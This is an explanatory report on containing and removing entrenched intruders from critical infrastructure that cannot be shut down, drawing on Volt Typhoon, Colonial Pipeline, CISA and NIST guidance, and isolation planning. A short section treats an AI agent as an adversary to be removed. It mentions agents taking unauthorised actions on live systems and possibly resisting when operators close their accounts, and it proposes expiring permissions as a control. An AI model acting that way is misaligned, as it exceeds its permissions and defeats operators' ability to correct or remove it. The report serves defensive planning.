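# Removing an entrenched adversary from infrastructure that cannot be switched off

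## The problem and the terms it needs

An entrenched adversary is an intruder, an insider or an AI agent with several independent ways to keep or regain control of a computer system. The usual remedy for a compromised office computer is to unplug it, wipe it and reinstall everything. Operators of power grids, hospital networks, water plants and telephone systems often cannot take their machines offline for that long, and some equipment becomes dangerous when it stops. Security responders and engineers have therefore developed ways to limit what an adversary can do and remove its access while the service keeps running. These methods are also relevant to the newer concern that operators may need to remove an AI agent that runs such a system.

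### An intruder in the login servers

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described a real case in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, an advisory it issued with the FBI, the National Security Agency and allied governments in February 2024. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, used an administrator's credentials to enter the network of a water and wastewater utility. Over nine months the group reached a file server, a domain controller (one of the servers that decide who may log in to what) and a server next to the computers that control physical equipment. The intruders looked through that last server's saved connections, which potentially gave them access to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation.

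Suppose the manager of such a utility learns all this while the pumps are running. Every obvious move can do harm.

Intruders who are left alone can keep collecting passwords. At one victim, Volt Typhoon probably copied the password database from three domain controllers over four years. They also remain free to act, and the American agencies judged with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical equipment. Leaving intruders in place to study them prolongs these risks, even when there is a good reason to do it. In November 2023, the FBI told the Littleton Electric Light and Water Department in Massachusetts that the same group was in its network. Federal officials wanted to keep studying the intruders' methods, which left the utility exposed for about another month, according to the American Public Power Association, the trade body for community-owned utilities. The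 whole intrusion lasted 10 months, according to The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility's systems for 10 months*.

Shutting everything down stops both the intruders and the service. In May 2021 criminals attacked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel carrier, with ransomware, a program that scrambles files so that the attacker can sell the key. Urgent Communications' *4 big mistakes to avoid in OT incident response* recounts that the company also shut down the systems that ran the pipeline, although the ransomware had not reached them. The pipeline halted on 7 May and did not fully restart until 12 May, according to MITRE's *Loss of Availability* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques. The company itself stopped the fuel as a precaution, which may have been reasonable given what it knew that day.

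The remaining option is to clean up at once by deleting the intruders' programs and changing the passwords they are known to hold, then carry on operating. But this can leave the intruders with access that nobody has found yet. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*, published after intruders compromised the SolarWinds network-monitoring software in 2020, told the worst-affected organisations to complete every step, in order, or risk leaving the adversary inside undetected for a long time. Completing every step is also disruptive. After responders have traced the intrusion and tightened the network's defences, they begin the removal by cutting the organisation's network off from the internet, and later they reboot all servers and workstations.

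### The machines and the ways in

Information technology (IT) handles information, while operational technology (OT) monitors or controls physical equipment. A water company uses IT to bill customers and OT to run its pumps. The two now use many of the same networks and operating systems, but the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes large differences in how long they last and how they are maintained. An office machine lasts three to five years, and its owner can usually reboot it when it malfunctions. An OT component lasts ten to fifteen years, may run an operating system its maker no longer patches, and may have only one supplier able to service it. Its owner has to plan an outage days or weeks ahead.

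In OT, a controller is the computer that directly operates a pump, breaker or valve. A household thermostat is a small controller that reads the temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off. Industrial controllers repeat the same loop in cycles that last from milliseconds to minutes. Operators set the target value from a screen, and many field devices can then act without further instruction from the control room. Some equipment will therefore keep working in an emergency after the office network has gone, but a controller with malicious instructions can also keep following them.

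A safety system is equipment that brings a process to a safe state when the process exceeds its limits. One example is the cut-out that shuts off an overheating home boiler even when the thermostat has failed. Engineers traditionally kept industrial safety systems physically separate from the ordinary controls. NIST notes that some modern designs let the two communicate, or combine them in one device from one vendor. These designs give operators more information, but may also give an intruder a route to the safety system, which is the last line of protection.

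On the office side, the most valuable target is usually the directory, the central service that controls who may log in to what. It runs on servers called domain controllers. Most large organisations use Microsoft's Active Directory, and *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five allied agencies, warns that control of it brings privileged access to every system and user it manages. Intruders can stay inside it for months or years. Removing the most determined of them may take anything from resetting every user's password to rebuilding the directory. The staff doing this work probably log in through the same servers.

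The management network is the set of separate connections through which administrators configure machines and network equipment throughout the infrastructure. An adversary who can use it to reconfigure a router can undo a barrier that responders have just put up. The SolarWinds intrusion was so serious partly because monitoring servers like those it compromised can hold credentials for routers and other network devices. CISA told affected organisations to change every password and key used to manage those devices, and to check the devices' internal software against the manufacturer's reference values.

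A foothold is any account, program, device or credential through which the adversary can act or return. A burglar with a copied door key, an unlatched window and the alarm code has three footholds, and changing the lock removes only one. Volt Typhoon's footholds were mostly valid passwords. The group rarely used malicious programs once inside, so a virus scan would have found little. At one victim, however, it planted hidden relay programs on two servers, one of them part of a telephone contact centre.

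Containment is when responders limit what the adversary can reach or do without yet removing it. Removal, which security staff also call eviction, takes away every foothold, so that the adversary cannot act or return without breaking in again.

### Why the system has to stay on

"It can't be switched off" is a common objection to both, and it can mean three different things.

Infrastructure may be impossible to switch off because people depend on its output. Electricity is the clearest example, since other services fail without it. NIST describes how losing a communications link to a power grid's control system could lead operators to take a large generator offline. That would cut power at a substation, unbalance the grid and black out a wide area, affecting refineries, pipelines and water treatment. The difficulty is maintaining supply, so a substitute source can help. A hospital with a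 working generator, for example, can do without the grid for a while. It also helps to know which systems are vital, meaning the smallest set needed to keep the critical service running, because everything else can be shut down. Some operators have an isolation point, a place built in advance where they can disconnect the vital systems and keep them running.

Stopping or restarting may also be dangerous in itself, regardless of who is waiting for the product. If a glass furnace goes cold with its load inside, the glass sets solid. SANS, a security training organisation, warns that isolation and automatic shutdowns borrowed from office practice can damage industrial equipment or create unsafe conditions. A shutdown procedure worked out by the plant's engineers helps, given enough time to follow it, but a spare supply does not.

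The remaining possibility is that the adversary has arranged for damage to follow. The trigger is the command, missed signal or condition that sets off the damage, and neither a spare generator nor a careful shutdown procedure would disarm it. NIST's 2012 *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* gives a simple example. A malicious program on an infected machine regularly sends a test message to another machine. When a responder pulls the network cable, the messages fail, and the program responds by overwriting or encrypting the whole disk. NIST offered this as a possibility and named no victim, so the example is little evidence of how common such triggers are.

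Which of these an operator means determines whom to ask. Customers and public authorities know how long they can manage without the service, and the plant's engineers know whether it can stop safely. Investigators have to look for a trigger, and they may be unable to rule one out. A plant can face all three problems at once.

### The standard response

Most organisations' response plans derive from that 2012 NIST guide, SP 800-61. It sets out a cycle: prepare; detect and analyse the incident; contain it, eradicate it and recover; then learn from it and prepare better. Recovery means returning systems to normal operation, typically from a known-good copy. This is a copy of software, settings or data that defenders have good reason to believe the adversary never altered.

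NIST replaced the guide in April 2025 with a third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) explain that the old cycle suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and a separate team could usually finish with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so they spread the work across the six functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Lessons feed back continuously instead of through a review at the end, as in the old cycle.

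The new scheme keeps the sequence of contain, remove and recover but drops most of the instructions for carrying it out, because the details change too often and differ too much between organisations for one fixed document. CISA evidently saw a need for such guidance, and published a planning tool for responders in July 2025. *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* describes the tool as addressing a critical gap, the need for a clear understanding of how to contain and evict adversaries properly.

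Both editions rely on being able to take a machine out of service. NIST's 2012 examples of containment were shutting a system down, disconnecting it from the network and disabling some of its functions. Nelson and colleagues suggest moving a compromised computer to an isolated repair network. For recovery, they list rebuilding systems, and they add that the hardware of every compromised machine may need to be replaced if the adversary is highly sophisticated and its methods are only partly known. These steps are routine for an office laptop, but any of them would cause an outage on the only server that can open a floodgate.

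NIST's 2012 guide lists service availability among the criteria for choosing a containment strategy. The 2025 revision recommends that organisations weigh the disruption that recovery will cause, and allows for senior leaders to decide whether to shut down a critical service. This guidance covers who should decide and what to consider, but gives much less help once leaders have decided that the service must stay up. CISA goes a little further, instructing Volt Typhoon victims to disconnect the network from the internet while taking care not to disrupt critical functions or, if that is impossible, to shut off all non-essential traffic. In May 2026 NIST issued a draft for factories, *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack*, built around attack scenarios that it developed with industry. The general sequence evidently needs adapting for equipment of this kind.

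### Four adversaries

How an adversary will react to removal depends on what it is there for.

A spy has reason to keep quiet and leave the service working, because discovery ends the supply of information. In April 2026, CISA and agencies in several other countries warned that Chinese state-sponsored groups were using hijacked home and small-office devices to spy and steal data, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026).

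An extortionist, such as the group that attacked Colonial Pipeline, wants to be paid and so needs the victim to believe that the damage can be undone or avoided. The extortionist may stay hidden for weeks but has to reveal the intrusion when demanding payment.

A saboteur wants to cause damage, so defenders have little to offer in a negotiation. In Ukraine in 2015, the Sandworm group opened circuit breakers and cut off power to thousands of businesses and households for about six hours. MITRE also records attacks on American water utilities in 2026 in which the adversary temporarily shut down a well and treatment plant, and operators returned to manual operation.

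Responders rarely know at the start which of these they are facing. Volt Typhoon behaved like a spy, collecting passwords and doing little else, and kept footholds in some networks for at least five years. The American agencies still concluded from its choice of targets and pattern of behaviour that it was preparing for sabotage. NotPetya, a destructive program released in 2017, looked like ransomware.

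The AI agent fits this list badly. An AI agent is an AI model with tools, credentials and software that let it take many actions towards a goal. An operator may have deliberately given the agent access that a human intruder would have to steal. The agent may also be part of the vital systems. If it sets the pumping schedule, for example, somebody else must be ready to take over that job when it is removed. Its harmful behaviour may come from how it pursues an assigned task, with no payment or foreign government behind it. However, operators have the advantage of being able to set the agent's terms in advance. For instance, they could give it only expiring permissions, which lapse unless a service outside the agent's control renews them.

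The case for applying the older methods to AI agents rests mostly on analogy. Agents took unauthorised actions on live systems in 2026, but there is no known, fully documented case of an agent holding critical infrastructure hostage. Parts of the analogy look sound. A cancelled password, for example, stops working no matter who or what was using it. The analogy is a much weaker basis for predicting how an agent will behave. Responders can guess what an extortionist will do because they have dealt with many and know the motive is money. Nobody has comparable experience of an AI agent in control of a power grid when the grid's operators begin closing the agent's accounts.

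## Deciding when to act against an intruder

Responders who discover an entrenched adversary can watch it, contain it or try to remove it. They often combine these, for instance by blocking the route to the pump controllers while still tracing stolen passwords in the office network. Timing is difficult because early action limits the damage but may warn the intruder before responders have found its other footholds. An intruder who sees one stolen account stop working can switch to another, hide more carefully or bring forward an attack. Waiting gives investigators time to find more footholds but leaves the intruder free to act.

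### A simple model of waiting

A small model shows how these considerations pull against each other. It is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from real incidents.

Suppose responders wait t days before they attempt removal. Each day of waiting brings expected harm c. A failed removal, meaning one that misses a foothold, costs F. The chance of failure starts at 100% and shrinks as investigators find footholds at rate r, so that after t days it is e^(−rt). The total expected cost is then:

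C(t) = ct + F·e^(−rt)

One more day of waiting adds c to the first term and takes about rF·e^(−rt) off the second. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the saving is larger than the added harm. The two are equal when e^(−rt) = c/(rF), which gives the best wait:

t* = (1/r)·ln(rF/c)

If c is at least rF, even the first day costs more than it saves, and the best wait is zero.

The table takes F as $100 million. A search rate of 0.1 a day halves the chance of failure roughly every week.

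| Harm per day (c) | Search rate (r) | Best wait | Chance that removal fails | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5m | 0.1 | 30 days | 5% | $20m |
| $0.5m | 0.2 | 18 days | 2.5% | $12m |
| $5m | 0.1 | 7 days | 50% | $85m |
| $10m or more | 0.1 | none | 100% | $100m |

When an intruder causes $5 million of harm a day, the best plan is to attempt removal after a week. The attempt has an even chance of failing, but waiting longer would be worse.

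Responders often cannot tell a patient spy from a saboteur, so they may badly misjudge c. If they wait 30 days because they think the harm is $0.5 million a day when it is really $5 million, the expected cost is about $155 million, compared with $85 million if they had acted after seven days. If they act after seven days against a fairly harmless intruder, the expected cost is about $53 million, compared with $20 million if they had waited 30 days. With these numbers, waiting too long adds more to the expected cost than acting too soon.

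At $5 million a day, any wait is also a loss if the search rate is below 0.05, because investigators learn too little to justify the risk.

The model holds c constant, although an intruder may do nothing for months and then cause all the harm in one afternoon. It also assumes that the intruder adds no footholds during the search and does not notice it. It treats failure as final, but responders can usually try again, though the intruder will be warier. In the model, a removal on day zero is certain to fail, which overstates the risk if the intruder has little more than one stolen password. If the chance of failure started at 50%, the best wait in the first row would drop from 30 days to 23.

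A successful removal also disrupts the service. This affects how long the defender should wait only if the disruption does more harm at some times than at others, which it usually does. A grid operator, for example, would much rather disconnect systems in mild weather than in a heatwave.

Waiting may also benefit one party and endanger another. At the Littleton utility, federal officials stood to learn from the delay, while the utility carried the risk.

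Containment is the most important omission. If responders could cut the harm from $5 million a day to $0.5 million without alerting the intruder, the expected cost would drop from $85 million to $20 million, and they could afford to search for a month. Containment would then be worth up to $65 million, less the cost of any disruption it caused. But the intruder may well notice a blocked connection, so containment can reveal that responders know about the intrusion, which is the secret they were waiting to protect.

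### Official advice on acting too early

In its SolarWinds guidance, CISA put tracing the intrusion before removing the intruder. It warned that if the intruder had administrator-level credentials, fixing individual machines or accounts would "likely not lead to the adversary's removal from the network". An agency that could not confirm all its credential activity was harmless had to assume the credentials on its SolarWinds server were compromised. CISA also told responders to keep their plans off compromised systems. An intruder who can read the administrators' email could otherwise learn when they intend to act.

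This advice concerned a Russian intelligence service that in many cases might have had access for months. Another week of searching probably added little to the harm already done, while a botched removal could have left the spies in place for years. In the model, c is low and F is high, which favours waiting.

Removal then required three to five days without an internet connection (a later section describes its phases). CISA's *Disconnect Internet-facing Boundary Controllers* (2025) gives reasons for disconnecting a whole network at once. Disconnection ends live control from outside and stops stolen data from leaving. It may also surprise the intruder, leaving less time to prepare a response. Disconnecting one office at a time would lose much of that surprise.

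CISA urges extreme caution about disconnecting from the internet. Disconnection will probably interrupt the organisation's work, and a single remaining internet connection can reduce or eliminate the benefit. Before they act, responders need to know which systems cannot go offline, which tasks will stop, what staff can do instead, how they will communicate and how they will reconnect. A utility's telephones, for example, may depend on the connection it plans to cut.

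Where full disconnection is not feasible, CISA suggests firewall rules that drop traffic to and from infected machines. These rules are less disruptive, but responders must already know which machines to block. Full disconnection does not require that knowledge, so it is more useful against footholds that nobody has found. Neither measure reliably stops a program that is already inside and needs no further instructions.

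### Intrusions that take hours

In late 2026 American officials began to put more weight on speed. CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) concerns attackers who use AI agents to automate stages of an intrusion. CISA had responded to many such incidents in federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. The agents used familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses, but they worked faster, reached more organisations and tried more varied routes.

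The head of the FBI's Cyber Division said in a video that attackers using ARTEX, one of these tools, went from targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access in less than three hours (Otto, 2026, *FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools*). The FBI did not say how common that pace was, so three hours is better read as a warning than as an average. Still, planning to watch an intruder for 30 days makes little sense if most of the harm may come in the first few hours.

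Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, presented CISA's alert as a call for speed. CISA specifically asks organisations to name people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident, and to rehearse their plans. Any gain in speed comes from agreeing on these actions before an incident. CISA also wants teams to be able to preserve forensic evidence rapidly, since hurried containment can destroy it.

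The new advice is therefore easier to reconcile with the SolarWinds guidance than the headline suggests. Responders can contain an intrusion within minutes and still trace its footholds before trying to remove them. The two approaches do conflict over surprise, because a quick block alerts the intruder. Losing surprise may be serious against a spy who has been careful for years. It probably matters less against an automated attack that is already trying many routes at once, since the software may move on from a blocked account whether or not its user suspects discovery. Nobody appears to have measured this, and a skilled group could use fast tools and still keep a few quiet footholds in reserve.

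### Colonial Pipeline, May 2021

Colonial Pipeline had no chance to watch its intruders, because it learned of them from their ransom note. The group, DarkSide, had been inside for at least eight days by then. The earliest evidence dates from 29 April 2021, when someone logged in to a remote-access system with an employee's username and password, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Colonial believed the attackers had exploited an old remote-access profile that required only a password and that it had not meant to keep in use. They took nearly 100 gigabytes of data in two hours and encrypted office systems.

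Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, described the first morning to a House committee (*Testimony of Joseph Blount*, 2021). Just before 5:00 on Friday 7 May, an employee found the ransom note on an office system and told the operations supervisor in the control centre, who ordered a halt. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55, and by 6:10 they had confirmed that all 5,500 miles of pipeline had stopped. Colonial had not shut down the whole system before, except for a couple of hours at the turn of the millennium.

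At that point the company knew that its office network had ransomware, but not where the attack had started, how far it had spread or whether it had reached the computers that ran the pipeline. Staff could not rule out an accompanying physical attack either, and they later drove more than 29,000 miles to inspect the line. Blount told senators that a shutdown was worthwhile if there was a one per cent chance that the intruders had compromised the control systems (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022).

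Stopping the pipeline on a one per cent chance is justified only if the harm prevented would be at least a hundred times the harm the shutdown causes, and Blount gave no estimate of either. Damage to a pipeline carrying 100 million gallons of fuel a day could be very serious. But the line also supplied about 45% of the East Coast's fuel, and one senator said nearly 16,000 petrol stations ran dry. Drivers fought in queues and filled rubbish bags with petrol. A month later, investigators from the security firm Mandiant had not confirmed any evidence that DarkSide had reached the control systems.

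Nobody had that finding on 7 May, but it raises the question of why the pipeline stayed off for so long. Stopping it took 15 minutes, and staff kept the line under pressure so they could restart it more quickly. Colonial then had to scan its systems and restore the office computers it needed to operate the pipeline safely. Crews ran small sections by hand, but the operations team concluded that repairing the computers would be quicker than running the whole pipeline that way. Many of the people who knew how to run it manually had retired or were about to.

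On the evening of 7 May, Blount decided to negotiate, and the company paid 75 bitcoins, then worth about $4.4 million, the following day. He knew that the FBI discouraged ransom payments, but not how much of the network the attackers had affected or how quickly the company could recover without their help. Colonial turned out to have good backups, but Mandiant needed days to work through them. Blount said he paid to have every available tool for restarting the pipeline, and that his main worry on the first day had been fuel for ambulances and other emergency services.

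The attackers supplied a decryption tool, and Blount told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that it worked "to some degree". Colonial began returning all its lines to service on the evening of Wednesday 12 May. Seven of its finance systems were still being restored in the week of the Senate hearing, a month after the attack. Blount's testimony does not establish how much sooner the pipeline restarted because of the payment, and he was defending his own decision. The Justice Department later recovered 63.7 of the bitcoins, but that was lucky, and other victims cannot plan on it.

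### Who decides, and on what evidence

Colonial had prepared for the decision to shut down its pipeline, but not for the decision about paying a ransom. Everyone in the company, from the chief executive to operators in the field, had authority to stop work if they believed the system's safety was at risk. The supervisor could therefore halt the pipeline without waiting for an executive to weigh the loss of revenue. The emergency plan contained no guidance on ransoms, so Blount had to decide within a day whether to pay, with help from lawyers and negotiators whom the company hired during the incident.

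Giving every employee the authority to stop operations suits equipment that can be stopped safely. A pipeline company can tolerate a mistaken halt of an hour or two. A hospital cannot let every employee disconnect its intensive-care systems, and a furnace may be ruined before a manager can reverse a shutdown. There, it makes more sense to give staff on duty a short list of actions that engineers have already tested. They might close a supplier's remote access, disable an account or cut the link between office and control networks. Senior leaders would keep the decisions that could interrupt service for days, such as a full disconnection or an attempt to remove the intruder. They also need a deputy who can decide when they cannot be reached.

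The FBI has taken up the same problem in Countershift, a 90-day campaign that it launched alongside CISA's alert. gHale (2026), in *As Threats Evolve, FBI Helps Operators Keep Pace*, reports that the campaign's advice includes deciding in advance who can act in an emergency. Mboizi (2026), in *FBI Countershift Pushes for Faster Cyber Response*, notes that this extends to approving actions that may interrupt critical services. For small operators, naming a decision-maker will not be enough. Harry Thomas, of the security company Frenos, described someone at a small water utility who receives an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what to disconnect without stopping the water. Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, quotes him calling for federal money for shared overnight monitoring and for regional responders who understand industrial systems. A utility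 without such help can still work out what to disconnect before an emergency and write it down.

The person on duty also needs to know when to use the authority. In the model, waiting stops being worthwhile once the daily harm reaches rF, or $10 million with the figures above. Nobody can measure that harm directly during an incident, so operators can choose events that suggest the danger has risen sharply, such as a stolen account appearing on a server next to the control network. CISA's alert mentions two other useful signs, sudden bursts of activity and disabled security tools. Operators can then match each event with an action, which the person on duty takes unless there is a specific reason not to.

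Setting these thresholds beforehand helps because the evidence during an incident is usually poor and the pressure severe. It also guards against delay, since investigators who are learning a lot from an intruder can always find a reason to watch for another day, and a manager facing an expensive shutdown can always ask for more proof.

A false alarm can trigger a fixed threshold, and so can an adversary who has read the plan and wants the operator to stop the service. The thresholds that trigger fastest should therefore lead to actions that are easy to reverse, such as closing one account or one connection. A full stop should require better evidence about the control systems themselves, but staff can apply that rule only if they can check those systems quickly. At Colonial, by Blount's account, that check probably took days.

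## Keeping the service running while vital systems are isolated

Colonial needed some of its office computers to run the pipeline safely, so it could not cut off the infected office network and keep pumping fuel. Other operators can prepare to isolate their vital systems, which means disconnecting them from every other network while they continue to deliver the service. Once the last connection is cut, an intruder working from outside can no longer send them commands. The controllers keep running their local loops, and staff take over what the lost connections used to do, for example by reading a tank's level at the tank or telephoning a neighbouring utility.

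### Six steps towards isolation

In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber-intelligence agency, set out a method in *CI Fortify: Advice for isolating vital systems*, issued with CISA and other partners.

An operator starts by identifying its vital systems. Some may be in the office network, where nobody thinks of them as part of the plant. Managers may also call a system vital even though the water would still flow without it, as the agency's Heidi Hutchison pointed out in iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*.

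The second step is to identify critical customers, such as military sites and emergency services, and set a target for supplying them, in megawatts or gallons a day. The target may be well below normal output, which would make it easier to meet by hand. Power companies can supply one customer ahead of another when they run short, but CISA's acting director said in a briefing that water systems do not work that way, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

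Engineers then sort machines and networks into groups that are about equally critical and exposed to attack, so they can put barriers between the groups.

The fourth step, mapping the connections, is probably the most laborious. Staff record every connection between the vital systems and anything else, including suppliers' remote access, cloud services, other utilities, and radio, mobile and satellite links. For each one they note who owns it, what information it carries, how long the service can manage without it and whom to call in an emergency. Some are easy to miss. During attacks on American water utilities in July, CISA (2026) warned that the attackers' targets included cellular modems that operators, suppliers or installers had fitted and might never have documented.

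Using the map, the operator builds isolation points and gives the vital systems whatever they need to run alone. Finally, it writes an isolation plan, tests it and keeps a paper copy. The agencies recommend periodically isolating all the vital systems together, because testing one system alone may not reveal that it depends on another.

The target of running in isolation for three months comes from an earlier version of CI Fortify, which the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) wrote for Australian operators. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also asks operators to prepare for up to three months, while CISA asks for "weeks to months". Hutchison told iTnews that a company can get by without its billing system for a week or two, but three months would hurt, so the target makes managers plan for it. The figure is therefore better read as a planning tool than as a forecast of how long attacks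 last.

### A transmission company cuts its links

The agencies illustrate the plan with a fictional electricity transmission company that runs its substations from a control room and cuts its outside connections in five stages. The agencies list only the cuts, so the losses in this table are inferred from what each connection would normally carry.

| Stage | What the company cuts | What the intruder loses | What the company loses |
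|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote workers' access to OT | The use of passwords stolen from people working at home | Quick repairs by engineers who are off site |
| 2 | Remote access to OT from the company's own premises | The use of a hijacked office computer to operate the controls | The convenience of working from a desk; staff must go to the control equipment |
| 3 | Every link between OT and other networks | The route from the office network, and a way to send stolen data out | Automatic transfer of readings, work orders and software updates |
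| 4 | Lower-priority links to other utilities' OT | A route in through a compromised neighbour | Some live data about neighbouring parts of the grid |
| 5 | Everything that remains | The last network route from outside | Automatic coordination with the rest of the grid |

The early stages disrupt the company little, since staff can switch off remote access in minutes and restore it almost as fast. The third stage is more disruptive, but it would probably have blocked Volt Typhoon's route at the water utility, where the group moved through the office network to a server next to the controls.

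Complete isolation is especially awkward for a transmission company, which carries power from other companies' generators to other companies' customers. In the diagram accompanying the example, the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* places the fifth cut between the company and the independent system operator, which balances supply and demand across the grid. After that cut, the control room can still operate its own breakers, but its staff may have to agree each change with the system operator by telephone. The system operator must also be ready for those calls, and the agencies advise companies to work through such arrangements with their partners beforehand.

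The agencies designed the plan for a period when the general threat is getting worse, and a company that has found no intruder reveals little by tightening access in stages. When a company knows it has an intruder, however, cutting links gradually gives them warning, and someone who loses remote access one day may spend the next planting a program that needs no connection. The company may then do better to skip straight to the third or fifth stage, for the same reason that CISA advises disconnecting a whole network at once. The agencies want operators to define in advance what will trigger each stage, and those triggers should include finding an intruder as well as a worsening international crisis.

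Staff also have to check that the isolation is holding, because an intruder might restore a connection, or an engineer might do so to send a file. They can inspect routing tables, which list where network devices should send traffic, and regularly test whether a machine on one side can reach the other.

### Dependencies that surface after the cut

An operator can disconnect the right cables and still lose the service some time later, because control systems often depend on the office network for basic functions. If control-room accounts are in the company's main directory, staff may be unable to log in when they can't reach it. Machines may also rely on the office network to translate names into network addresses or to assign those addresses. If they lose a shared time signal, their clocks drift apart, so the times in fault records no longer match and software that checks the time may reject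 valid messages.

Shared hardware is harder to spot. One physical computer can run several virtual machines, which are simulated computers. A control server and an office server may therefore run on the same computer and store their data on the same disks, so nobody can disconnect one without affecting the other. Backups and controllers' settings files may also be in office storage, out of reach when engineers need them.

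Other dependencies take weeks to appear. Digital certificates, which let machines prove their identity, expire. Some industrial software has to check its licence with the vendor. A certificate with 30 days left would still work during an afternoon's isolation test but fail in the second month, so a successful short test is weak evidence that a plant can run alone for three months. Comparing every expiry date with the target isolation period would catch some of these problems with little effort.

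The remedy is to build local versions of these services inside the control network, with their own login servers, clocks and backups. That costs money and gives staff more equipment to maintain.

In a national crisis, many operators would depend on the same engineers, fuel, water-treatment chemicals and incident responders. They may also share a telephone company. A nationwide outage at the Australian carrier Telstra on 8 July 2026 interrupted emergency calls, card payments and regional trains in Victoria, iTnews reported. An isolation plan that depends on staff telephoning each other needs a second way for them to talk.

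### Separate equipment and separate settings

Two networks are physically separate if they share no active equipment, such as switches, routers or servers. Isolation is the ability to disconnect the vital systems and keep operating. A plant might have entirely separate control equipment, connected to the office by a single cable, and still fail when somebody unplugs the cable because the controls need data from the office. The agencies treat separation as a precondition for physical isolation, since an operator cannot unplug a switch that both sides are using.

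Many companies divide their networks through switch settings rather than physical separation. A virtual local area network, or VLAN, makes one physical switch behave like several. The switch labels each message and delivers it only to ports in the same group. This is cheap and quick, but an intruder in the management network can log in to the switch and reconnect the groups. Reconnecting physically separate networks would require someone on site to plug in a cable.

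The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore call such settings "minimally effective" for separating vital systems from others, and accept them only as an interim measure. Operators who rely on them have to protect the management network first, preferably with its own cables and dedicated computers for administrators. The agencies have a similar concern about software that configures a whole network from one place, because an intruder who took control of it could reconfigure the network as easily as an administrator can.

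Complete physical separation is impractical for some operators. A power company with substations hundreds of miles apart may have to send its control traffic over a telephone company's lines. The agencies recommend encrypting that traffic with dedicated devices that only the operator's most trusted network can manage. Encryption can prevent an intruder at the telephone company from reading or altering commands, but it cannot keep the line working. Companies that have dedicated fibres depend less on shared lines.

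A data diode is a compromise that lets data travel in only one direction, so a control room could keep sending readings to the office without receiving anything back. But many programs expect an acknowledgement and may stop working without one, so the agencies advise getting expert help before installing a diode.

### Running the plant by hand

Most of the recent experience comes from American water utilities. From 27 July 2026, utilities in at least seven states reported attacks, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The attackers changed the passwords and network addresses of controllers that anyone could reach from the internet. Staff could no longer monitor some equipment or, in some cases, control it. A few utilities lost pressure or had flooding.

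In Braham, a Minnesota city of about 1,700 people, the attackers turned off the well. City workers isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. Residents kept their supply because the water tower usually holds enough for two days, though the city asked them to use less. More than a week after the attack, the plant was still disconnected from the internet. The public works department has two people. The mayor said nobody could change the water treatment without being inside the plant (University of Minnesota Water Resources Center, *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems*, 2026).

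Plymouth, a Minneapolis suburb of about 80,000, had less time. At about 12:30 a.m. on 27 July it lost contact with 14 lift stations, which pump sewage towards treatment, and with the pressure sensors at two water towers. The public works director said in CCX Media's *One Week Later* (2026) that crews disconnected the systems from outside networks and switched to "full manual operation". If the pumps had stayed off, sewage could have backed up into basements. The City of Plymouth's *Communications restored at Plymouth water facilities* (2026) reported no effect on water levels or quality, and crews restored the links on the afternoon of 28 July.

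Having a buffer, such as Braham's full tower, matters more than the size of the city. Stored water gives staff time to drive to the site and work out what has happened, while a system without a buffer, such as Plymouth's filling sewers, needs people there almost at once. In Clayton County, Georgia, where a cyber-attack may have caused a pump station to fail at about 1 a.m., some customers had little or no water until crews restored pressure at around 4 a.m. A precautionary boil-water notice lasted until the next day, according to WABE's *Expert says Georgia water system attack highlights critical security deficiencies*.

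In March, after ransomware hit a server at the water plant in Minot, North Dakota, staff unplugged the server and ran the plant manually for about 16 hours, DysruptionHub (2026) reported. City officials said the water remained safe.

These cases are encouraging. The FBI and EPA concluded that the effects on a utility depended partly on whether it could switch to manual operation. But the attackers had mostly picked easy targets, and disconnecting the exposed equipment cut off their access. Keeping the service running would be much harder against an intruder who had spent years establishing footholds.

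Staffing is a separate concern. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time workers before allowing for illness and holidays. Braham has two people for all its public works. They could visit a plant every day for a week, but they probably could not staff one day and night for three months.

The Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro had to work manually for longer. After an attack in the early hours of 19 March 2019, it isolated all its plants and switched to manual procedures as far as possible (*Norsk Hydro hit by cyber attack*, Controls, Drives & Automation, 2019). Its Norwegian smelters kept running as normal, though with more manual operation. Four of its five business areas produced close to their usual output, which Hydro attributed to "work-intensive workarounds and manual procedures".

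The fifth, Extruded Solutions, which shapes aluminium into components for carmakers and builders, did much worse. Several plants stopped because they could not connect to their production systems. Two days after the attack, the division was at 50% of capacity, according to Insurance Journal (2019). After a week, three of its four units were producing at 70–80% and the fourth had almost stopped, and the company estimated its losses for the first full week at 300–350 million kroner, or about $40 million (AlCircle's *Hydro’s Extruded Solutions division now runs at 70-80% capacity*). After more than three weeks, Hydro still put the division's output at 85–90%, with "a lot of workarounds".

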